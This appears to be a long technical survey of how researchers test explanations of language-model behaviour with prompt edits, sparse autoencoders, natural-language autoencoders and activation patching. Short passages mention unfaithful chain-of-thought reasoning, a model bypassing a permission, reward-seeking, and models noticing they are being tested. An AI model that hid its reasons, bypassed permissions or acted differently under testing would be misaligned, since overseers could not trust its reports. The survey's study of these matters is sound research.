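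They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, which was also the logic behind the edits to the shutdown instructions. By this standard, "it was misled by the parameter names" is a good explanation if renaming the parameters prevents the mistake. Such an explanation doesn't have to describe any step inside the model, so it could pass this test without identifying the features involved.

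### Explaining a mistake by editing the prompt

The researchers' system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), automatically finds and investigates odd behaviour, at a cost of about two dollars per investigation. It samples 30 responses from a model on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it. An agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and samples 30 new responses after each one. Another model answers the same yes-or-no question for every response, so the rates before and after an edit can be compared. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

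In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function computes

$$\lfloor r \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}, \qquad 0 \le r < 1$$

where $r$ is a random number and the brackets mean rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma wrote that it lay between 2 and 9. According to the agent's report, the model often traced each step of the arithmetic correctly and then contradicted itself in the summary.

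| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Model asked to find bugs in the function | 43% |

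The two names caused many errors together but few separately, apparently because the pair suggests the two ends of a range. The rest of the script made no difference, and even a comment explaining the parameters barely helped. This explanation is more exact than most folk explanations, and it predicts the results of edits that the agent didn't try, such as renaming the parameters "ceiling" and "floor". But Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

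The same procedure can expose an unfaithful chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, every time, and its chain of thought gave the show's success as the reason. After the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Predictions with and without the tools

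To test the tools, the researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

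Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- The SAE tool returned the 15 most active features, with their labels, at each token that Opus chose.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations it receives as input. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models match or beat other methods on auditing benchmarks.
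- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description.

The table gives the AUROC for Opus and for two other models that repeated the test.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
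| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript-only score, and two of them lowered Gemini's score considerably. When the researchers varied the number of calls and tokens for Opus, the differences from the transcript-only score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95 per cent interval included zero. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. They don't seem to have failed because the starting score was already high, since they still didn't help in a further test on Qwen3-8B, with its chain of thought visible, that kept only the 933 claims on which the transcript reader was unsure.

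Opus did use what the tools returned. With the NLA, it changed its verdict on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on the true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on the false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools' outputs mention both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connect them. The NLA descriptions that Opus had requested included the causal link for only three of 479 sampled true claims. Reading the descriptions at every token raised this to only 1.2 per cent. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001. Opus may have taken the absence of a stated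 link as evidence that there was none, just as a person can read too much into a path missing from an attribution graph.

In one failure, reasonable descriptions misled Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc", a famous streamer. The name came from the default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. The NLA descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had come up with a well-known example. Without the descriptions, Opus had noticed the default and leaned towards the correct explanation.

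In a more successful case, Gemma had wrongly described a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA descriptions repeated that phrase at every token and contained nothing about decompilers. Opus inferred that Gemma had memorised the association, and raised the probability it assigned to the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.72.

### What the negative result covers

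The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The test therefore didn't use patching or steering, and its result isn't evidence against either method. Reading an activation can show that a concept is represented, which is the weakest kind of claim, but the predictor needed to know what would change the behaviour. The researchers suggest that getting this information may require access to the model's weights or circuits, or that it may be in the activations but current tools fail to extract it.

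A narrower experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong option. They collected cases where the model got the final question wrong. In half of these, it would have answered correctly without the square. A judge then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the square had caused the error.

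Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA by giving it activations from more layers and from earlier tokens, and by rewarding accurate claims late in training. Most scores rose, but the score for detecting the square's influence did not. That score also stopped improving after the first fifth of ordinary training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. However, the description came from the square itself, before the model had answered, so it would miss information that appears only as the model chooses its answer.

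The case for the tools rests on other uses. In a summary of the CHIVE results, Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can sample from a model can try an edit, whereas people most need interpretability when no clean edit exists. The behaviours they tested were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model writing code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. Anthropic often uses the tools in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it thought bypassing a permission was legitimate.

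But such a claim usually reassures people only because it implies a prediction. For example, if the model went ahead because it thought the bypass was legitimate, it presumably wouldn't have done so if it had thought otherwise. CHIVE tests predictions like this, and the tools didn't improve them. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence". They also note that most case studies in system cards don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

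Karvonen and colleagues found evidence against another defence of the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have considered. They took four published cases in which an NLA had supplied the explanation, including one where Claude answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly translated training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the explanation. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The researchers knew the explanations when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the result suggests that choosing between explanations is often harder than thinking of them.

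The tools seem to help weaker readers more. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B had. In the CHIVE test, Opus was the reader and the models it studied were much weaker, which left the tools less to add. They might be more useful to an auditor who is no more capable than the model being audited. The planted motives in the earlier successes were also easier to find than the causes of everyday behaviour, because a planted concept often stands out as something absent from the prompt.

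### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the way researchers train NLAs gives no assurance that the explanations are true. For an activation $h$, the first model writes a description $d$, the second turns $d$ into a reconstruction $\hat{h}$, and training reduces

$$\|h - \hat{h}(d)\|^2$$

A low error shows that the description contains enough information to reconstruct the activation. Suppose the description is that the state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second model may be able to reconstruct the activation from the first part alone. If so, the score would stay the same if the claim about softening bad news were deleted, or replaced with a false claim that didn't make the reconstruction less accurate. Šekrst and Geld call the first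 part identifying and the second characterising. They contrast this test with the Dallas experiment, where the swap to California could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

They cite as support an experiment from the original work on NLAs that removed individual claims from descriptions. Removing true claims about the input text harmed the reconstruction most, and removing false claims did more harm when they were close to the text's subject. So a false claim can still help reconstruction if it is nearly right. The experiment tested only claims about the text, not claims about what a state does.

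The argument shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, but the descriptions could still be true. It also can't fully explain the CHIVE result, because activation oracles, which learn by answering questions, didn't help either. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard NLA training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Descriptions can therefore become more informative without becoming more useful than the transcript.

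The problem is clearest for beliefs. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Making the prompts more realistic, or steering the model, moved this measure in the expected direction. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing the prompts' artificial style would produce the same results. The usual advice is to treat a description as a hypothesis and check it by other means, but for hidden beliefs and objectives in an ordinary model there may be nothing to check it against.

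They propose reporting the identifying and characterising parts separately and testing the characterising part by intervention. A researcher would edit the characterising clause, reconstruct the activation from both versions, and steer the model with the difference between the reconstructions. The NLA's developers did something similar. They changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, and the model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. The score can support the clause only if the edit changes the reconstruction, in which case the model's behaviour can provide evidence for or against the clause.

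### Training a model to predict itself

Researchers can train a model to give better explanations instead of reading its activations from outside. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts with claims about edits, and trained them to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from investigations it had run on itself.

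They then tested the models on a kind of prompt that the training hadn't targeted. Each prompt contained either the user's opinion on a moral question or a hint about a multiple-choice answer, and the model had to predict whether its response would change if the opinion or hint were removed. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Model and type of prompt | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
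|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Opus read the transcript and answered the same questions about each model. Training helped in all four cases, but the larger model still rarely reported any influence, and identified only 11 per cent of the answers that the user's opinion had changed. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC.

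Training models to write explanations in their own words worked less well. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger model got better at mentioning the hint or opinion only when it had affected that answer. Its accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model didn't improve. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, weak predictors did better and strong ones did worse, because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

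Models without this training can sometimes identify what they rely on. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to propose edits that would change their own decisions, and larger models succeeded more often. Guiding them with rationales in the prompt made the edits look more like human reasoning but less likely to change the decision.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

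A model that predicts its own behaviour could be using information that only it has, or it could have learned the same patterns an outsider would learn. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, call the first possibility privileged access. They trained models to predict the results of activation patching. For example, a model might predict whether the answer to "Paris is the capital of" changes, and to what, when an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the matching one. They also trained models to predict the effect of removing a hint. They scored both tasks by the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

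| Model explained | Experiment | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Patching | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Patching | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Removing a hint | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Without training, Qwen3-8B got only 5.0 per cent right on patching and 8.9 per cent on hints. After training, each model predicted itself better than the other model did, which supports privileged access. But little of the advantage on patching seems to come from examining the patched activation. When Li and colleagues withheld that activation, Qwen3-8B still scored 59.9, compared with Llama's 54.1 with it. A model may do well largely because it can work out its own answer to "Rome is the capital of" more easily than a model with different knowledge can.

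A closely related model can explain a model's features about as well as the model itself can. Li and colleagues trained models to describe what activates the features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and Llama 3 8B, a close relative with very similar activations, scored 77.0. Similarity between the two models' activations seems to matter more than whether a model is explaining itself.

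Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. Both times, the model predicting the other did as well as the model predicting itself. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may need more data to appear on such varied behaviour. The form of the question may also contribute, because CHIVE tests only whether behaviour changes, while an exact match in Li and colleagues' test also requires the new answer. For example, Llama led Qwen by only 77.5 to 75.1 at predicting whether patching would change Llama's output. The form of the question can't be the whole reason, since Qwen kept a large lead on the equivalent question about hints.

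A model's explanation may draw on what produces its behaviour even if an outsider can predict that behaviour equally well. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to describe how hints had affected an earlier version of itself, while penalising changes in its behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted slightly. Where the old and new versions behaved differently, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, although every training label described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

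Guo and colleagues then patched activations at many layers and tokens, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. Some of the correlation comes from the method, as with Yeo and colleagues' faithfulness score, which lacked a comparison like this one. But the difference between the two models suggests that the penalty led the model to use more of the same internal states for its answers and its explanations.

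## What to conclude when explanation and internal evidence disagree

Some of the explanations examined so far have held up much better than others. The table gives the best test supporting each one. For the explanation about carrying the 1, which was replaced, it gives the best test supporting the replacement.

| Explanation | Contrast set | Tool | Strongest test passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
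| "It worked out Texas first" | Dallas and Oakland | Transcoder features | Swapping in "California" gave "Sacramento" | Supported, alongside a shortcut |
| "It carried the 1" | All sums of two numbers up to 99 | Transcoder features | Swapping lookup features turned 1995 into 1998 | False |
| "It worked back from the user's answer" | Different suggested answers | Transcoder graph, prompt edits | The conclusion followed the suggestion | Supported |
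| "It misread the sentence, then corrected itself" | Versions that allow one reading | SAE features, patching | Vectors from the correct reading removed most of the effect on later text | Half right: the wrong reading stays in place |
| "It read 9.11 as a date" | Five pairs of decimals | Neurons | Turning neurons down cut errors by 21 per cent | Doubtful |
| "It noticed the ambiguity" | Questions and longer rewrites | Probes, steering | Steering made models decline or ask more often | Not established |
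| "Its instructions were unclear" | Reworded instructions | None | A clear priority gave full compliance | Plausible for Gemini, weaker for other models |
| "It did not recognise the name" | Known and unknown names | SAE features, dense directions | A dense direction at ordinary values reproduced 0.89 of the difference in Llama | Partly supported, but not through the published features |
| "The subject is singular" | "The nurse" and "The nurses" | SAE features | Ordinary values closed 0.95 of the gap | Supported |
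| "Its explanation drew on the hint" | Hints for different options | Fitted direction | One model of four passed, with a tiny effect | Not established |
| "This feature is reflection" | Reasoning and ordinary text | SAE features | Steering raised some scores | Mostly vocabulary |
| "It wants high reward scores" | The same messages as chat and plain text | Transcoder features | Inhibiting one group reduced three unrelated behaviours | Supported for the rhyme, weaker for the chocolate |
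| "The parameter names misled it" | Renamed parameters | None | Renaming cut errors from 87 to 3 per cent | Supported, with no internal step identified |

A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. A true explanation passes only if the researcher has chosen the right unit, the edit puts the model in a state it could really be in, and the rest of the model does not cancel the effect. Suppose each condition holds 80 per cent of the time, independently, and a false explanation passes 5 per cent of the time. A true explanation then passes with probability 0.8³, or 0.51. Someone who starts at even odds should be 91 per cent confident in the explanation after a pass, and still 34 per cent confident after a failure. To learn more from a failure, the researcher has to find out which condition, if any, failed.

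### A false explanation

Researchers can reject an explanation most confidently when they identify a different process that produced the behaviour, as they did for Claude's addition. They can also look for inputs on which the explanation and a rival predict different behaviour.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) did this with customs in 75 countries. One scenario concerns a birthday present in Indonesia, where people don't usually open gifts on the spot. When the prompt named only the country, Llama 3.1 8B's advice matched the documented custom in 58 per cent of scenarios. When the prompt also stated the opposite custom as a fact, the figure fell to 18 per cent. Someone seeing only the second set of answers might well conclude that the model contained little information about Indonesia.

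The researchers then stopped the answer from attending to the false statement. Correct answers rose from 25.5 to 88.9 per cent in scenarios where Llama had given the right advice from the country alone, but only from 7.3 to 13.9 per cent in the others. Gemma 3 12B behaved similarly. Ignorance therefore does not explain most of the errors in the first group.

Blocking a sentence in every layer is nearly the same as deleting it from the prompt, so the internal edit adds less to this than it might seem. It does rule out the possibility that processing the false statement had overwritten the model's knowledge at the other tokens.

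### The wrong unit

A true explanation can fail a test because the feature being tested matches the concept poorly. The features an SAE finds depend on how it was trained. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on tiny transformers that wrote strings in artificial languages, then ran the models on the SAEs' reconstructions. In a language of arithmetic expressions, with one type of SAE, an average of 99.9 per cent of the output was valid when the researchers normalised nothing, and none was valid when they normalised both the inputs and the reconstructions. Researchers would notice an SAE that performed this badly, but they could easily miss smaller differences.

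An SAE may also divide one concept among many features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, saw this tendency in GPT-2 Small and in toy models. Their task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then has John give something away. As a standard of comparison they built features directly from the known names:

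$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The supervised feature for Mary as the recipient is the average activation $a$ over prompts where she is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. Edits using some SAEs trained on the task's own sentences were about as effective as edits using these supervised features.

Researchers can use the same comparison to diagnose a failure elsewhere. If one SAE feature has no effect, but a group of related features or a supervised direction at the same token does, the single feature was too small a unit. This is roughly what happened with unfamiliar names in Gemma. If neither the group nor the direction has an effect, researchers can copy only the SAE's reconstruction error from the matched input. If that changes the behaviour, the SAE has missed something the model uses.

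In July 2026, Cho, Wu and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that are active on a single word and its variants, so their labels are hardly in doubt (*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*). They set these features to zero and measured the word's logit. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the logit fell significantly more than after removing other features of similar strength.

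Many of these effects are small. Features for content nouns made up about half of the sample, and removing one lowered its word's logit by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.522 for number features. The study therefore supports the claim that a single feature usually has a small effect on its own word's logit, but it does not show that one feature decides an answer.

The results also varied with the family of SAEs. After the edit, 96 to 98 per cent of the words for LlamaScope features stayed within twice their original rank at the same layer, so other features apparently carried the same information. For GemmaScope features on the two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62 to 71 per cent. The LlamaScope features came from Llama and DeepSeek models, so differences between the models may account for part of this gap. But when Cho and colleagues matched 627 features by word within the same Gemma models,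 two families of SAEs still differed in how much their features affected later layers. They advise repeating the ablation whenever the SAE changes, which seems sound.

### Neurons and weight components

One way to avoid these problems is to go back to neurons, which require no SAE and leave no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits seemed to need far too many neurons largely because of how researchers had measured them. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE features. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect circuit faithfulness.

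That removes one argument for SAEs but doesn't make neurons easier to name. A researcher still has to say what the 200 neurons stand for.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take apart the model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

where each component detects one direction in its input, $V_c$, and writes one direction to its output, $U_c$. Training looks for components such that only a few matter on any given input. It must be possible to remove the others in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. The researchers report less splitting of concepts than with transcoders, and they could edit the model's predictions of emotions by hand.

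Weight components may be better suited than features to explanations that name an action, such as carrying or copying, because a component is part of an operation rather than a state. The evidence so far comes from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and nobody has used the method on the kinds of explanation in the table.

### Features that follow the behaviour

A feature can match an explanation closely and still have little to do with the outcome. Arif and colleagues found one in Qwen-3.5-27B that predicted, before the model began its answer, whether it would resist a false statement about a custom. The feature's AUROC was 0.83, compared with about 0.91 for the model's full state at the same layer.

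Switching the feature on during the answer raised resistance from 46.2 to 49.5 per cent. This was 3.5 points more than switching on a random feature, with a margin from 0 to 7. Tripling the strength didn't raise the rate further, and switching the feature off didn't change it. The edits altered the wording of at least 83 per cent of the answers, so they did reach the output. Arif and colleagues conclude that by this layer many directions carry the decision and the feature only reflects it.

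Two of Che and Li's tests can distinguish this diagnosis from others. If it is correct, copying the whole vector at the same place should change the behaviour even though copying only the feature's value doesn't, and the feature should score close to zero on downstream rescue.

Features chosen with a probe carry the same risk. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested Gemma 2 9B when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. The study ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with a truthfulness probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features from the probe's list alone changed 6 per cent, though it moved the probe's score about five times as much. The gap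 was smaller on statements not used to select the features, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. Features chosen only for their alignment with a probe are therefore poor candidates for explaining the model's answer, though removing them still has some effect.

Menon and colleagues give a more extreme example. One of their SAE features was active only on adjectives, but fixing it at values across its whole range, including negative ones, did not visibly change the mix of words or the grammar of the output.

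### Compensation after an edit

An edit may also have little effect because the rest of the model makes up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer led another to contribute more, and interpretability researchers now call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it for a single attention head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

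where DE is the head's direct effect, the amount it adds to the logit of the correct word without going through later components. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On ordinary text the amount varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Rushing and Nanda doubted that one mechanism could explain it.

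Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that one can. On their account no backup switches on. Some components oppose the main one all the time, and when its signal weakens, so does their opposition. The researchers had four models judge statements true or false, found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict, and changed those neurons by degrees. They describe the contribution of a later component $r$ by a straight line:

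$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the main neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has its value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. A hypothetical component with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$ would contribute −1 in the unedited model, −0.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$. A backup that activates only after a failure would instead stay at −1 as $\lambda$ began to fall, then jump.

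Of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues could test, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neuron. Lines fitted to results at three strengths predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well, though the researchers acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. They chose the components because they promoted or suppressed words about truth, so the counts don't show how common such opposition is in general.

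Graded edits within the natural range are a good test for compensation by later components. Another is to hold those components at their original values and see whether the effect of the edit grows. The second test needs care, because it also blocks components that would have passed the effect on.

Llama's familiarity direction scored 0.89 on installation but only 0.07 on removal. A steady opposing component can't easily explain this gap, because it should weaken installation and removal about equally, at least as measured in logits. A second route to refusal fits the result better. Other routes are also a more general problem. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) report in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behaviour can return while the targeted feature stays fixed, so a feature can affect a behaviour without being the only way to produce it.

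### Edits that open a new pathway

The opposite error is an edit that works although the model doesn't normally use what the researcher changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when patching a single direction. Suppose one direction, $v_{\text{disc}}$, differs between two prompts but has no effect on anything later. Another, $v_{\text{dorm}}$, could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Neither explains why the model treats the prompts differently. Now combine them:

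$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}\right)$$

Suppose the activation along $v_{\text{disc}}$ is 4 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and the activation along $v_{\text{dorm}}$ is 0 on both. The activation along $v$ is then 4/√2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Copying the first value into the second run adds (4/√2)$v$, which is 2 along each of the two original directions. The activation along the dormant direction is now 2 instead of the 0 it has on both prompts, and the output changes.

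The researchers found such a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 Small by training it to change the output. Patching that direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. They consider the residual stream safer because an MLP's last matrix discards many directions, and these disconnected directions are then available to combine with others.

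Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching along a direction trained on film reviews moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire final state, so the rest of the state must have an opposing effect about twice as large as the full effect.

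Most of this excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects, and it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input. Researchers still dispute whether such cases involve a dormant pathway or two active ones that normally cancel, but the answer makes little difference when testing an explanation. If copying the whole activation at one place in the model has almost no effect, the model isn't using that place to tell the two prompts apart, however well a direction within the activation performs.

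SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output, so the problem should be milder for SAE features. Choosing features by the size of their effect on the output could bring some of it back.

### Explanations that hold at a coarser level

"It went along with what the prompt told it" describes the errors about customs much better than "it didn't know". The Qwen feature gives this explanation almost no support, but experiments on groups of layers do support it. Blocking attention to the false statement in only four of Llama's 32 layers raised correct answers by 29 points, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 layers raised them by 45. Blocking it in the same number of later layers made almost no difference. In Llama, eight attention heads accounted for nearly the whole effect, while eight heads chosen the same way in Gemma accounted for only 9 points.

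The explanation identifies a real route from the statement to the answer, although no single feature corresponds to that route. A sensible way to find the right level is to start with a unit large enough to produce the effect, then shrink it until the effect disappears. Larger units carry more information, so the contrast set has to rule out more alternative explanations. Blocking the statement shows that its content reached the answer by this route, but not why the model accepted it.

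When the statement came from a guide to local customs, none of the three models answered correctly more than 7.5 per cent of the time. When the user followed the statement with a doubt, the models answered correctly between 43 and 91 per cent of the time. A reasonable further explanation is that the models deferred to a source that sounded reliable, but nobody has yet tested this inside the models.

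### A real feature with a wrong explanation

The Qwen feature seems to track whether the model departs from what it was told, regardless of whether the statement was true. When the stated custom was false, the feature was active on 89 per cent of the answers that resisted it and 37 per cent of those that didn't. When the custom was true, the feature was active on 65 per cent of the answers that departed from it and 17 per cent of those that followed it. An observer who saw only the results for false customs might wrongly conclude that the model had noticed the statement was false.

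In *Decodability is Not Causality*, features associated with truth pushed the model towards the word "True", whatever the facts were. Editing these features could have changed how honest the answers were if the model answered wrongly by overriding a signal of truth. Removing 16 of them changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Random features had almost no effect and the answers stayed well formed, so the usual controls would not have exposed the mistake of treating these features as a signal of truth.

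Both mistakes became apparent in cases where the explanation doesn't match the behaviour, such as a true statement that the model rejects. A contrast set of only false statements can't reveal them.

### A worked test

Suppose a user writes that they have just moved to Leeds and asks what a plumber charges per hour. The model gives a price in pounds, and an observer explains this by saying the model inferred that the user lives in Britain. The numbers below are invented.

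The researcher writes 200 pairs of prompts that differ only in the city, such as Leeds and Lyon, with the same number of tokens in each pair. The researcher uses half the pairs to choose features and the other half, which have different cities, for the test. The measure, the logit of "£" minus the logit of "€", averages 3.0 on the British prompts and −3.0 on the French ones, a gap of 6.0. Before the test, the researcher decides that the features must close at least half of this gap and that a null control must close less than a tenth.

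Copying the whole residual stream vector at the city's token from the French prompt lowers the measure from 3.0 to −2.4. This closes 5.4/6 = 0.90 of the gap, so the token and layer are right. Copying only the values of the six SAE features with labels about Britain or France lowers the measure to −0.6 and closes 0.60 of the gap. A null control of the same size closes 0.05. The feature edit raises the logit of "€" by 2.0 and lowers that of "£" by 1.6, so it does more than damage the original answer.

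The researcher next looks for the source of the missing 0.30. The best single feature closes only 0.12 of the gap, so testing it alone would have been misleading. Copying only the SAE's reconstruction error closes 0.20, and other features presumably account for most of the rest. An edit at half strength closes 0.32, about half as much as the full edit, so there is no sign of a backup mechanism switching on.

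"Leeds" might still promote "£" directly, without any representation of the country. The researcher therefore tests the same six features on another question, which side of the road the user will drive on. Copying the French values closes 0.52 of the gap between "left" and "right", while the control closes 0.04. A direct link between cities and currencies would not explain this effect.

Finally, the researcher checks the part of the explanation about the user. The features are as active in "My sister lives in Leeds" as in "I live in Leeds", so they represent the country the city is in rather than where the user lives. The test supports the claim that the model gave pounds largely because it connected Leeds with Britain. To test whether the model worked out the user's location, the researcher needs another contrast set, in which the user and the sister live in different countries.

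Other results would have led to other verdicts:

| Whole vector | Six features | Null control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | The features carry much of the effect |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | The features are the wrong unit or only follow the behaviour; try a supervised direction |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Not established: most of the effect isn't specific to the country |
| 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.05 | The edit exceeds what the model does at this place; check for cancelling parts |
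| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | The edit has probably opened a pathway the model doesn't normally use |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | The wrong token or layer, or a false explanation |

The last row would not be enough to reject the explanation. The researcher would have to repeat the test at other tokens and layers, and ideally would also find what produced the "£" instead.
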